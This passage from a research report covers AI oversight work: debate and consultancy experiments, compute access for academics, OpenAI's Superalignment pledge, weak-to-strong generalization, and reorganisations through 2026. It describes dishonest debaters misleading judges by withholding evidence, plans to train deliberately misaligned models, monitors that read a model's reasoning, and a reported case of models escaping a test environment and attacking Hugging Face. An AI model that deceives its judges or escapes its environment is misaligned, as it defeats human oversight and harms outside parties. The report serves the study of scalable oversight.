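Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They also kept only the better half of 32 judges and allowed up to five minutes for each judgment. These judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% after reading both rounds. When the payment rules gave judges more reason to abstain if unsure, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

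The group got a better result after changing most of the design. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges saw only the passages of the story that debaters chose to quote. They could question both debaters and prolong the debate for as long as they liked, though prolonging it slightly lowered their score. The 19 participants, including 12 undergraduates from NYU's debate team and six members of the research team, acted as both debaters and judges. For comparison, some judges talked to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time, an arrangement the researchers call consultancy.

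Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The debates were also about a third shorter. Dishonest consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time, often by withholding the passage that would have settled the question.

The judges' scores were less impressive than their accuracy. Each judge assigned a probability p to the right answer and scored log₂ p, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who was 95% confident scored about −0.07 if right and −4.3 if wrong, so a few confident mistakes could cancel out many correct answers. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Always answering 50% immediately would have scored −1, slightly worse than the debate average but better than the consultancy average. The consultancy average would still have been below −1 without the penalty for extra rounds.

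It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the arguments. The experiment had no condition in which judges saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, and in the earlier study all of the gain came from quotations. The amount quoted can't explain the result, because advisers revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%). But an honest debater can quote the one passage a liar would leave out, and judges might have done nearly as well with that passage alone. Consultancy is also a pessimistic baseline, since a real assistant would probably not argue for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues intended it as a worst case of what RLHF might produce.

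They repeated both set-ups with GPT-4 in place of the human experts and found no real difference in accuracy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 chose its evidence poorly, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated passages it had already used. It was also bad at misleading judges. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one.

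### Debates between language models

A few months later, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got models to debate usefully. They used stories from the same collection and again hid them from the judges. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds. For each turn, each debater wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another copy of the model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. A tool marked which quotations appeared in the story, so the judge could tell when a debater had invented one.

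The table lists the results beside those from NYU. In the rows for Khan and colleagues, "no expert" means judges saw only the question and the two answers.

| Study | Debaters or advisers | Judges | No expert | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
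| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

For this study, the team recruited 30 human judges, kept 21 after a test, and paid for more than a thousand hours of their time. Judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who only read a finished transcript. This suggests that the judges' questions were not why the NYU debates worked, though the comparison is imperfect because people wrote those debates.

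The most useful result for oversight is that model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved faster at defending the right answer than the wrong one. In consultancy, where a single adviser argues to the judge, more persuasive advisers made judges less accurate. This is a reason to worry about RLHF, which also rewards a single model for winning approval, although consultancy exaggerates the danger.

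Khan and colleagues point out that their debaters differed from the judges only in having read the story. A future model might also reason better than its judge, and quoting the text would not close that gap. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), AI judges gained little from debate, which is another reason not to assume that Khan and colleagues' result carries over to other tasks.

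The paper's acknowledgements show in unusual detail what such a study needs. Its lead author, Akbir Khan, was at University College London and had a grant from a British research council, a university scholarship and money from a philanthropic fund. MATS, a mentoring programme, paid two of the other main contributors for part of the project. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied model access through their programmes for outside researchers. Anthropic and FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit, also gave money. Four of the ten authors list Anthropic as an affiliation, including Bowman and Ethan Perez, who had worked on the first NYU study.

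So a university researcher led the study, but it was hardly independent of the companies. There is no sign that this affected the findings, and the study found GPT-4-Turbo to be a more persuasive debater than Anthropic's own models. Company help may have had more influence on whether the study happened at all. An equally able student who knew no one at Anthropic could have bought the same queries, but would have had to find the money and advice elsewhere.

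Picking the best of 16 arguments changes what a model submits without changing the model. *AI safety via debate* had proposed training debaters to win, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did so. Judges became more accurate as the trained debaters got stronger. In one test, each model wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's, so the judge read the same kind of transcript as when two separately trained advisers each made their case. The models trained for debate still led to more accurate judgments, so the training seems to have changed how they argued even when they could not reply.

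### Bowman's move to Anthropic

Both 2022 papers list Bowman only at NYU, the 2023 paper lists him at NYU and Anthropic, and the 2024 paper lists only Anthropic. He began a sabbatical at the company in 2022 and stayed on. During the leave, he wrote on his university page that he was spending most of his time leading a research group there. He still advised research at NYU but was not taking new students. According to NYU's *Advising and Admissions*, he was also not recruiting research staff or visitors for the 2023–24 and 2024–25 academic years. Bowman now describes himself as on long-term leave and says he led the university's Alignment Research Group from 2022 to 2024.

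He was already on sabbatical when he announced the NYU group. In his launch post, he argued that language models were improving quickly and largely by accident, and that another decade or so of such progress could produce systems with human-like abilities in most kinds of reasoning and planning. He thought alignment was the obvious field for people with his training because many of its open problems looked like ordinary research on language processing. He also considered debate and amplification among the best-examined ideas available, but noted that researchers had done little to test them on real models.

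These convictions and skills explain why he took up alignment, but he doesn't say in the post why he would do it at a company. One complaint in the post suggests that access mattered to him. He wrote that academics often underrated language models because they relied on old systems or on ones small enough to be "practical to run on academic clusters". But he added that ten minutes with OpenAI's paid service should be enough to refute some of their claims, and anyone at a university could do that.

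He returned to the subject in a February 2023 interview with Christopher Potts, one of his former doctoral supervisors (Potts 2023, *Podcast episode*). He said some very capable researchers risked not being taken seriously because people outside academia thought academics had no interest in the progress being made. He had seen this more clearly, he said, as he got closer to "the industry heart" of the field. He hoped his NYU group would stay connected to the companies, to small nonprofits such as ARC, and to mainstream university research. He also thought academics could study the limits of models, since commercial incentives might not reward that work.

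Bowman's earlier work, which he describes in the interview, also helps explain why his group's first experiments took the form they did. As a doctoral student at Stanford, he led the creation of a dataset of about 500,000 sentence pairs. Managing the online workers who wrote them took eight or ten weeks. At NYU he did the same with a wider range of texts. So when he became interested in debate, he already knew how to get large numbers of strangers to write and judge short texts. A complexity theorist with the same budget and models might well have used proofs to study debate.

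The change in Bowman's access did not move him from theory to experiment. He was already running experiments on debate before his papers listed a company affiliation, and he continued afterwards. NYU did lose a supervisor when he moved, and Perez had also gone from NYU to Anthropic by early 2023. Two departures are too few to establish a trend, but they show how a company can benefit from university research without paying for most of it.

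### What four chips can do

The earlier figure for a typical academic's chips comes from an April 2024 survey of 50 researchers at 35 institutions, reported in *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024). About 60% of respondents were doctoral students. Respondents could typically use four chips for days at a time, while the best-off could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Two-thirds rated their university's computing at three out of five or lower. One said waits for chips could last up to two or three days, and another said waits were much longer around deadlines.

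Access to chips varied widely. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four consumer graphics cards in a desktop computer, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 Nvidia H100s, the company's newest chips at the time. Khandelwal and colleagues found their respondents through social media, Slack channels and word of mouth, so the survey gives a rough picture rather than a reliable average. It is also more than two years old.

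To find out what such resources allow, Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long it would take to train several models from scratch. Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, originally took 64 chips three days to train. Four A100s could train it in 41 days, or in 18 with better software settings. About $130,000 of new equipment could do it in 8 days, and $4,000 of consumer cards could do it in 108. A version with 6.9 billion parameters would take four A100s 170 days.

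Four A100s running at 40% of top speed would take about 20 years to repeat GPT-3's training. In about four months, they could perform as many operations as the RLHF that turned GPT-3 into the largest InstructGPT, but they could not hold the model. At two bytes for each of its 175 billion weights, GPT-3 fills 350 gigabytes before training begins, and the four chips have 320 gigabytes of memory between them. A copy of the weights would therefore not have been enough for academics to run oversight experiments on the largest models, because the usual university machine could not even fine-tune them.

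This was a much smaller obstacle with small models. Between 70% and 80% of respondents used their chips for work such as fine-tuning, running finished models and training small ones. Some 57% analysed what models do, and 17% trained models with fewer than a billion parameters from scratch. These groups overlap. The figures leave out anyone who had given up on chips altogether, since a survey about GPUs mostly attracts people who use them.

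Khandelwal and colleagues think the shortage slows science as well as individual careers. Their example is CLIP, an influential model that connects images with text. Researchers at first credited much of its success to the way it was trained, and it took three years for controlled experiments to show that the training method mattered less than they had thought. Oversight research could have the same problem if only companies can afford to rerun the experiment behind a striking result with one part changed.

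### Access to closed models

The debate experiments needed different levels of access. The 2022 studies needed none. Khan and colleagues mostly needed queries, but they also used the probabilities that OpenAI's service returned for GPT-4-Turbo's words to choose the most persuasive argument. Ought had depended on the same feature. Training a debater requires fine-tuning, and looking inside one for signs of deliberate lying requires access to its activations. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees were describing gaps of this kind in 2023 when they said that whether a project went ahead often depended on access.

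Outside researchers also couldn't inspect OpenAI's training data. The stories in these experiments are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 had probably been trained on them. Debaters are supposed to know the story, but a judge that can recall the plot is no longer a non-expert. Khan and colleagues tested for this by asking model judges the questions without any arguments. The judges scored 48%, about what guessing would give, so they probably could not recall the answers.

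Companies did help outsiders, but mostly with queries. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, a post from around 2024, lists what each company had provided up to then:

- **Anthropic** gave free queries to some researchers with grants from Open Philanthropy and credits of about $1,000 to others. It allowed no fine-tuning or deeper access, with one exception for a researcher the post calls Ryan.
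- **OpenAI** let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4o. In 2023 it gave a few academics, including Jacob Steinhardt and Daniel Kang, the chance to fine-tune GPT-4, and it had shown GPT-4 to a few safety researchers before release.
- **Google DeepMind** released the weights of its smaller Gemma models and tools for studying their activations, but offered no fine-tuning or deep access to its frontier models.
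- **Meta** released the weights of its Llama models.
- **Microsoft and xAI** had done nothing of the kind.

Only a handful of people got the deepest access. A company has good reasons to be selective, since fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training and a stolen frontier model would be very valuable. But selection also favours researchers the company already knows and trusts. Other scientists may then be unable to repeat the work, and researchers who want their access renewed have a reason to avoid embarrassing the company.

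The post's list of what outsiders need includes "helpful-only" models, which a developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. These are particularly important for debate experiments, which need a debater that lies as well as it can. Michael and colleagues suspected that training for helpfulness and honesty was partly why GPT-4 lied so badly, and they warned against relying only on models trained this way. If the dishonest debaters are artificially weak, debate will look safer than it is. Khan and colleagues likewise could not say whether debate would work on a model that was really trying to deceive.

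Companies can also take away access that outsiders have come to rely on. Khan and colleagues gave each debater a scratchpad that the researchers could read but the opponent and judge could not. In 2024, OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, but it showed users only a summary of that reasoning. An outsider who ran the same debates with such a model could still read the arguments but would find it harder to learn how a debater had planned its lie.

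### Whether poor access led to theory

Bowman's launch post for the NYU group promised "empirical work with large language models for the foreseeable future", and about a dozen researchers signed up at the start. The group had people do the arguing while models were bad at it, then switched to models as they improved. Some of its members joined companies.

Timing explains NYU's use of human debaters better than limited access to models does, as it did at OpenAI in 2019. When OpenAI gave the NYU group access to GPT-4, a model far more capable than anything on sale in early 2022, the student debaters still did better. More access in 2022 would therefore probably not have given the group a model that debated well enough to be worth studying.

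The simplest experiments were also affordable. Judges' pay in the first NYU study came to between $5,000 and $6,000, assuming they answered every question in all three versions and were right about 65% of the time. That excludes the writers' pay and Amazon's fees. Time was scarcer. Michael and colleagues needed nearly a year to get from their first trials to final results, a long time for a doctoral student who has to publish.

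NYU is a biased sample, however, because Bowman's colleagues were mostly specialists in language processing, who were never likely to take up complexity theory. Someone who had left experiments for theory because of a lack of chips would not appear in their papers or in a survey of GPU users. Poor access could still have kept some mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists in theory who might have tried experiments if they had been easier. But the NYU work does show that theory is not the only option for researchers with poor access.

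A stronger counterclaim is that outsiders already have enough access for most questions. Researchers have done a good deal of serious work with open models and cheap queries, including all the projects in Anthropic's fellows programme. They can also show that an idea works on a 7-billion-parameter model and leave a company to try it on a larger one. This division of labour is reasonable when the company is interested and reports what it finds.

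Published papers are a poor guide to what outsiders lack, because they report only the experiments that people could run. Only Anthropic, for example, could have found that its best weak-to-strong method did not carry over to Claude Sonnet 4. In debate research, outsiders can take an open base model with no prior training in honesty, train it to lie, and see whether a judge catches it. They can also tell a frontier model to defend an answer and watch it argue. But to find out whether a judge would catch a frontier model trained to deceive, they would need a company either to let them train one or to run the experiment and publish the result.

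## OpenAI's Superalignment team: a compute promise and a break-up

Outside researchers need a company's cooperation for some experiments, but researchers inside a company also have to compete for its chips. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI appeared to settle that competition in advance by announcing a new safety team called Superalignment and promising a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem the team was working on. By the following May, both the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it.

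The team was supposed to work out how people could control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a four-year deadline. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who already ran the alignment team that Christiano had started. Most of Leike's existing team joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). They had been training models on human feedback and training them to help people evaluate other models' work, so they had chosen experimental work before OpenAI promised them more computing power.

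The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of compute. To train it on work that people can't judge, the team would use AI systems to help judge that work and study how training on easier tasks carries over to harder ones. The team would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its checks caught them.

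Each part of this plan needs models to work on, and OpenAI called the whole thing "fundamentally a machine learning problem" in its announcement. Leike also had a more modest goal than Christiano's worst-case standard. He said in 2023 that nobody knew how to align a vastly smarter system, and that people alive today might never manage it. He wanted to align the next generation of models, which he thought much easier. That is a belief about method, but it also suits a researcher who will have those models to work on.

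### Twenty per cent of what?

OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. The summary at the top of the announcement included the 20% figure but omitted the four-year period.

The pledge covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, so it would not grow with the company. The wording did not specify how quickly OpenAI had to provide it. If the compute was a set of chips, a fifth of them might be used for alignment for the whole four years. If it was a fixed quantity of computing, OpenAI could spread a fifth of that quantity over the four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI never told the team which it meant. The same person thought the company might intend to provide 1% or 2% a year at first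 and most of the total in the fourth year.

Let S be the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose, for illustration, that the company could use S in the first year and twice as much in each year after that. The table shows what share of its total compute would go to alignment.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four years together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of S every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
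| 5% of S every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1% of S for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

The first reading gives alignment four times as much compute as the other two, but its share still falls to 2.5% by the end because the company has grown eightfold and the pledge has not. On the second reading, alignment gets 0.05S a year, and its share shrinks from 5% of the total to about 0.6%. Zack Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, made this point in a comment that thezvi collected in *OpenAI* after the resignations, and was puzzled that people thought the commitment was big. Leike's statement at the launch that 20% "is not a small amount" was also reasonable, since no academic or nonprofit group working on alignment had anything comparable.

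The announcement was also vague about who would get the compute. OpenAI pledged it to superintelligence alignment and expected "many teams" to contribute, with Superalignment as its main bet in basic research. The company could therefore count compute used by other teams towards the 20%, including compute used to put new methods into products.

### What the team received

Kahn spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said the team never received close to 20% of the July 2023 compute. It drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips when a new project came up between reviews, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

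A New Yorker article about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a more exact figure. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told the magazine that the team had 1% to 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money. The company disputes this. The article's two reporters discuss it with a Lawfare editor in Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*.

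If these figures are right, OpenAI fell well short of both readings that spread the compute evenly. Even the smaller one called for about 5% in the first year. Under the third reading, OpenAI had not yet broken the promise, because it still had three years to deliver the rest. But the team had only four years to solve the problem, and it couldn't do much with chips that arrived in the last year.

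Kahn's sources disagree about when the team's problems with compute began. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman, then reinstated him within days after the staff rebelled. Sutskever had voted to fire him. He lost his seat on the board and, according to the sources, never worked at the company again, although he did not formally leave until the following May. Five sources said the compute problems got worse after this, because nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. A sixth said the problems had been there from the start.

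If the sixth source is right, the board crisis did not cause the shortage, and the team was losing out to other uses of the chips. The two accounts are compatible if an existing shortage got worse. The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and some may have been angry about how it had treated the team. Still, they agree that the team was short of compute, and Leike said publicly that it had sometimes struggled for compute.

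The compute shortage stopped some of the team's more ambitious ideas, according to one of Kahn's sources, but the team kept running the experiments it could rather than turning to theory. The best known of these experiments used GPT-4, which few people outside OpenAI could have trained.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

By 2023, researchers had studied how to supervise superhuman AI mostly in theory or on toy problems. In most of their experiments on real models, people supervised AI that was not superhuman. Burns and colleagues wanted a set-up that kept the difficulty of supervising superhuman AI but could still produce results quickly. Since no superhuman model existed, they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superhuman AI.

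The experiment had three steps:

1. Fine-tune the small model on correct answers, then have it label a new set of examples. It gets some of them wrong.
2. Fine-tune the large model on these flawed labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

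performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score from the third step. If the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

A student model could do better than the teacher whose mistakes it learned from because a large model has already learned a lot about most of these tasks from its training text. A model that can write complicated code, for example, has probably also learned something about whether the code does what the user wanted. The labels only have to indicate which part of what it has learned the researchers want it to report.

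Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task. The first was answering language questions with two possible answers, drawn from 22 public sets on subjects such as ethics and common sense. The second was finding the best move in chess puzzles. The third was predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, which is the grader's job in RLHF.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | Most successful change |
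|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence raised it from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest teacher and strongest student |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps | Teaching in several small steps helped a good deal, especially for the largest students |
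| ChatGPT preferences | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the conversations themselves added roughly 10 to 20 points |

On language questions, it helped to add a training reward for sticking to a confident answer, even when the teacher's label disagreed. The student then copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. The added reward did not help on every set of questions, and it could make results slightly worse when teacher and student were close in size.

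On chess, the researchers had each model teach a slightly larger one until they reached the largest. The same method gave only small gains on language questions and none on ChatGPT preferences. Leike's hope of using each generation of models to align the next depends on something similar.

Results were worst on the task closest to everyday oversight, where a grader trained on weak labels recovered only about a tenth of what it could have learned. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably work badly on superhuman models. They offered their improvements as evidence that progress was possible, but did not recommend deploying them. In 2026, Anthropic got similarly disappointing results when it tried its best weak-to-strong method in its production system.

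### A test of ARC's worry

The experiment is also relevant to the problem of the diamond in the vault. ARC's theorists feared that a network trained on human answers would learn to report what a person would believe instead of the answer its own information supported. A student model that learns to predict its teacher's labels, including the mistakes, fails in the same way.

Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which means the students had picked up some of the mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, a student learning ChatGPT preferences often improved at first and then got worse before it had seen all the training examples once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 more points of the performance gap, and about 15 more on language questions. But the researchers could find that moment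 only by checking against the correct answers, which nobody would have for a superhuman model.

More surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for human teachers. GPT-4 was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, but not on large amounts of text containing small models' mistakes, and a later model may predict very easily what a person would say. Christiano's kind of breaker would only need to describe such a model, and an experiment on GPT-4 can't rule it out.

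The team could test one of its other doubts, that today's models do well only because their training text already contains human-level answers to these questions. The researchers had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, teach a newer image model that had learned from pictures without any labels. The student did much better than AlexNet. So a weak teacher can sometimes draw out something a model has learned by itself, at least in image classification.

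### Who else could have run it

A university group could have run the AlexNet test, and the researchers released code for the language experiments. But outsiders in 2023 could not have repeated the main experiment at its original scale, for three reasons.

Outsiders could not fine-tune the base version of GPT-4. Even the few academics to whom OpenAI gave early fine-tuning access lacked the matching series of smaller models they needed. OpenAI's models shared a general design and a set of training data, and the largest had used about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The best-known open series for this purpose, Pythia, ran from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All of its models trained on the same amount of text, so the largest used only about 170 times as much compute as the smallest. Outsiders also lacked the private ChatGPT preference data, without which they would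 have missed the least encouraging result.

Theorists, on the other hand, could start work as soon as they had read the paper. *Quantifying the gain in weak-to-strong generalization*, by Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur, appeared five months later. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), another mathematical treatment, cites it among the follow-up work. Charikar and his co-authors studied a simplified case in which the student adjusts only its final layer, can in principle represent the right answer, and can also represent any average of two functions it can represent. If errors are squared and there is plenty of data, then:

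student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

The disagreement here is the gap that remains after the student has fitted the teacher's labels as closely as it can. Suppose the teacher's average squared error is 0.20 and the student can't get closer to the labels than 0.08. The student's error is then at most 0.12. The student improves on the teacher because it can't represent some of the teacher's mistakes. If it could reproduce every label exactly, the guaranteed gain would be zero.

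This matches Burns and colleagues' finding that students that copied fewer mistakes did better. It also implies that a student flexible enough to imitate its supervisor perfectly has no protection against copying the supervisor's mistakes. A company had run an experiment that outsiders could not afford, and university theorists then explained part of the result without access to the models.

### Ten million dollars for outsiders

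OpenAI also offered money to outside researchers. Its *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced a $10 million programme with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Academic groups, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Applicants needed no experience in alignment and would hear back within four weeks of the deadline.

The largest grant available was more than ARC spent on theory in all of 2024. Theorists could have applied under weak-to-strong generalization, but the other directions the programme named were mostly experimental, such as interpretability, AI help with evaluation, resistance to attacks, and test problems for models. If funding influences researchers' choice of method, the programme probably moved more people towards experiments than towards proofs.

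Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for compute and other research costs. At $2 to $4 an hour for an A100, $75,000 buys 18,750 to 37,500 hours, enough to run four A100s for about six months to a year. That would roughly double what a typical academic had. OpenAI promised money but did not mention access to its models in the announcement, so a student could have run a small version of the weak-to-strong experiment more easily but still could not have trained GPT-4.

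### Leike's reasons and the company's reply

Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. Fortune (2024) quoted Leike as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its "core priorities" for some time, until they reached "a breaking point". In his full statement, which thezvi reproduces, Leike wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for this research. He now believed the company should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, alignment and effects on society. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months.

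He wanted more compute for the same research and a company that took a wider range of risks seriously. Nothing in the statement suggests he had lost faith in experiments.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied in a joint post that they could not imagine every possible future and so needed "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". They were willing to delay releases until models met their standard for safety. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would emphasize testing the models it was developing much more than theoretical approaches to making later ones safe.

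That reading is fair about testing but less fair about theory. Superalignment had done very little that this report would call theory, and the reply listed scalable oversight among the hard problems the company still had to solve. The leadership changed which kind of experiment it emphasised. A company can learn from testing its next model whether it can release that model, whereas a weak-to-strong experiment is about supervising models that may be years away. A company under pressure to release products has an obvious reason to prefer testing the next model, even if it believes in both kinds of experiment.

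OpenAI told the remaining members of the team, which had numbered about 25, that it was moving them to other groups. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that the company said it had begun integrating their work more deeply into its research weeks earlier. Google and Meta had also spread their safety staff across other teams. The companies argued that safety work should happen everywhere, while critics thought a separate team had a better chance of getting resources and being heard.

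### New employers, similar methods

Leike went to Anthropic and Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, according to Fortune (2024). Three other members had already left. William Saunders, who had worked on Ought's film-review experiment before joining OpenAI, resigned in February and declined to say why. In April OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both co-written the weak-to-strong paper, accusing them of leaking information. thezvi considers the alleged breach technical and harmless. Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund, and Saunders testified to a US Senate subcommittee about safety at AI companies.

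None of these five is known to have made theory their main work, though they could have tried. ARC was hiring theorists around that time, and Christiano had left OpenAI for theoretical work three years earlier. Leike instead joined another company with frontier models.

Some of the research moved to Anthropic with the people who had worked on it. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, a main author of the 2023 weak-to-strong paper, is also an author of the 2026 Anthropic study in which AI agents reduced ten alignment failures. Anthropic had earlier set copies of Claude to work on weak-to-strong generalization. This combined two of Superalignment's ideas by having an automated researcher study how weak supervisors can train strong models. Other researchers stayed at OpenAI, including Bowen Baker, another main author of the 2023 paper, who published experiments there in 2025 on catching a model's misbehaviour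 by reading its written reasoning.

The break-up therefore seems to have changed the researchers' employers much more than their methods. However, it is a poor test of what happens when an experimenter loses access to models and chips, because Leike gained a new supply as soon as he gave up the old one. Little can be learned from Sutskever's case, as his company has published almost nothing about how it works. The break-up does show that a shortage of compute inside a company does not necessarily turn experimenters into theorists, since they can run smaller experiments for a while and then leave for a competitor.

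OpenAI also kept working on oversight after they left. Six weeks after the break-up, it introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. Nat McAleese and colleagues, including Leike, described it in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. To get code with known mistakes, the researchers paid contractors to insert bugs into ChatGPT's programs and describe each one as if they had just found it. The contractors also compared criticisms, which taught the model which ones were useful.

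CriticGPT caught more bugs than people paid to review the code. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a reviewer. People working with it found about as many real bugs as it found alone, with fewer false alarms. Its critiques were close to the first step of a debate, but no second system responded to them.

The work had an immediate commercial use. CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless, including many in tasks unrelated to code. Correcting such data improves the product whether or not it helps anyone supervise a superintelligence. The project was among the team's easiest to justify to a manager who wanted better models, and it continued after the team broke up. This is only one case, though, and the project was nearly finished when Leike resigned, so its usefulness may not be why it survived.

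### Limits on publishing

In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who led a team that advised OpenAI on its readiness for human-level AI, also resigned, saying he wanted more freedom to publish. He had helped write the company's publication rules and thought some constraints were reasonable for a business, but they had become too much for him.

Brundage worked on policy, so his complaint is not direct evidence about oversight research. The Superalignment team had released its main paper with code and reported results unflattering to RLHF, the method behind ChatGPT. Publishing constraints could still affect which experiments people outside the company hear about, and a researcher's list of publications would not show this. They also give people who care about publishing a reason to leave that is unrelated to compute.

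### Reorganisations up to 2026

OpenAI has reorganized its safety work several times since then. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had broken up a group of seven and moved its members elsewhere. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls this group Superalignment's successor, but that description is misleading. According to Platformer, OpenAI created the group in 2024 to promote the company's mission of ensuring that human-level AI benefits everyone, so its end probably had little effect on oversight research.

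A larger change came in July 2026, when OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work needed to play an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models and products. According to The Next Web, critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation has less power to delay a release. Both may be right, because people who work beside the developers find out about problems sooner but also report to someone whose job includes getting the model finished.

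Later that summer the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. The report came weeks after OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disputed the report, but the Financial Times did not withdraw it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said on 18 August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

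Both sides describe separate leaders for separate risks, but they disagree about whether that arrangement is still a team. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reported that Brockman defended the changes as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", which is much the same reason the company had given for dissolving Superalignment. Preparedness measured what models could do, so its reorganisation is better evidence of how OpenAI handles releases than of how it studies oversight.

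### Compute for safety today

There is still no public figure for how much compute OpenAI devotes to alignment research. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said, without giving a number, that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment" for Astra, a model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 chips.

The only recent figure is for monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training and was adding new monitoring. If a job uses 100 units of compute and monitoring adds 20, monitoring uses a sixth of the total. The match with the 20% promised in 2023 is a coincidence. The earlier figure was a share of a fixed stock of compute for research into methods that did not exist yet, while the new one is the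 ongoing overhead of monitoring current models.

Even so, the monitoring figure shows that OpenAI will commit substantial resources to safety in some circumstances. By August 2026 its models had already attacked another company, and its ability to keep running them depended partly on monitoring. Superalignment, by contrast, had asked for chips to prepare for a danger that most of OpenAI's customers had never encountered.

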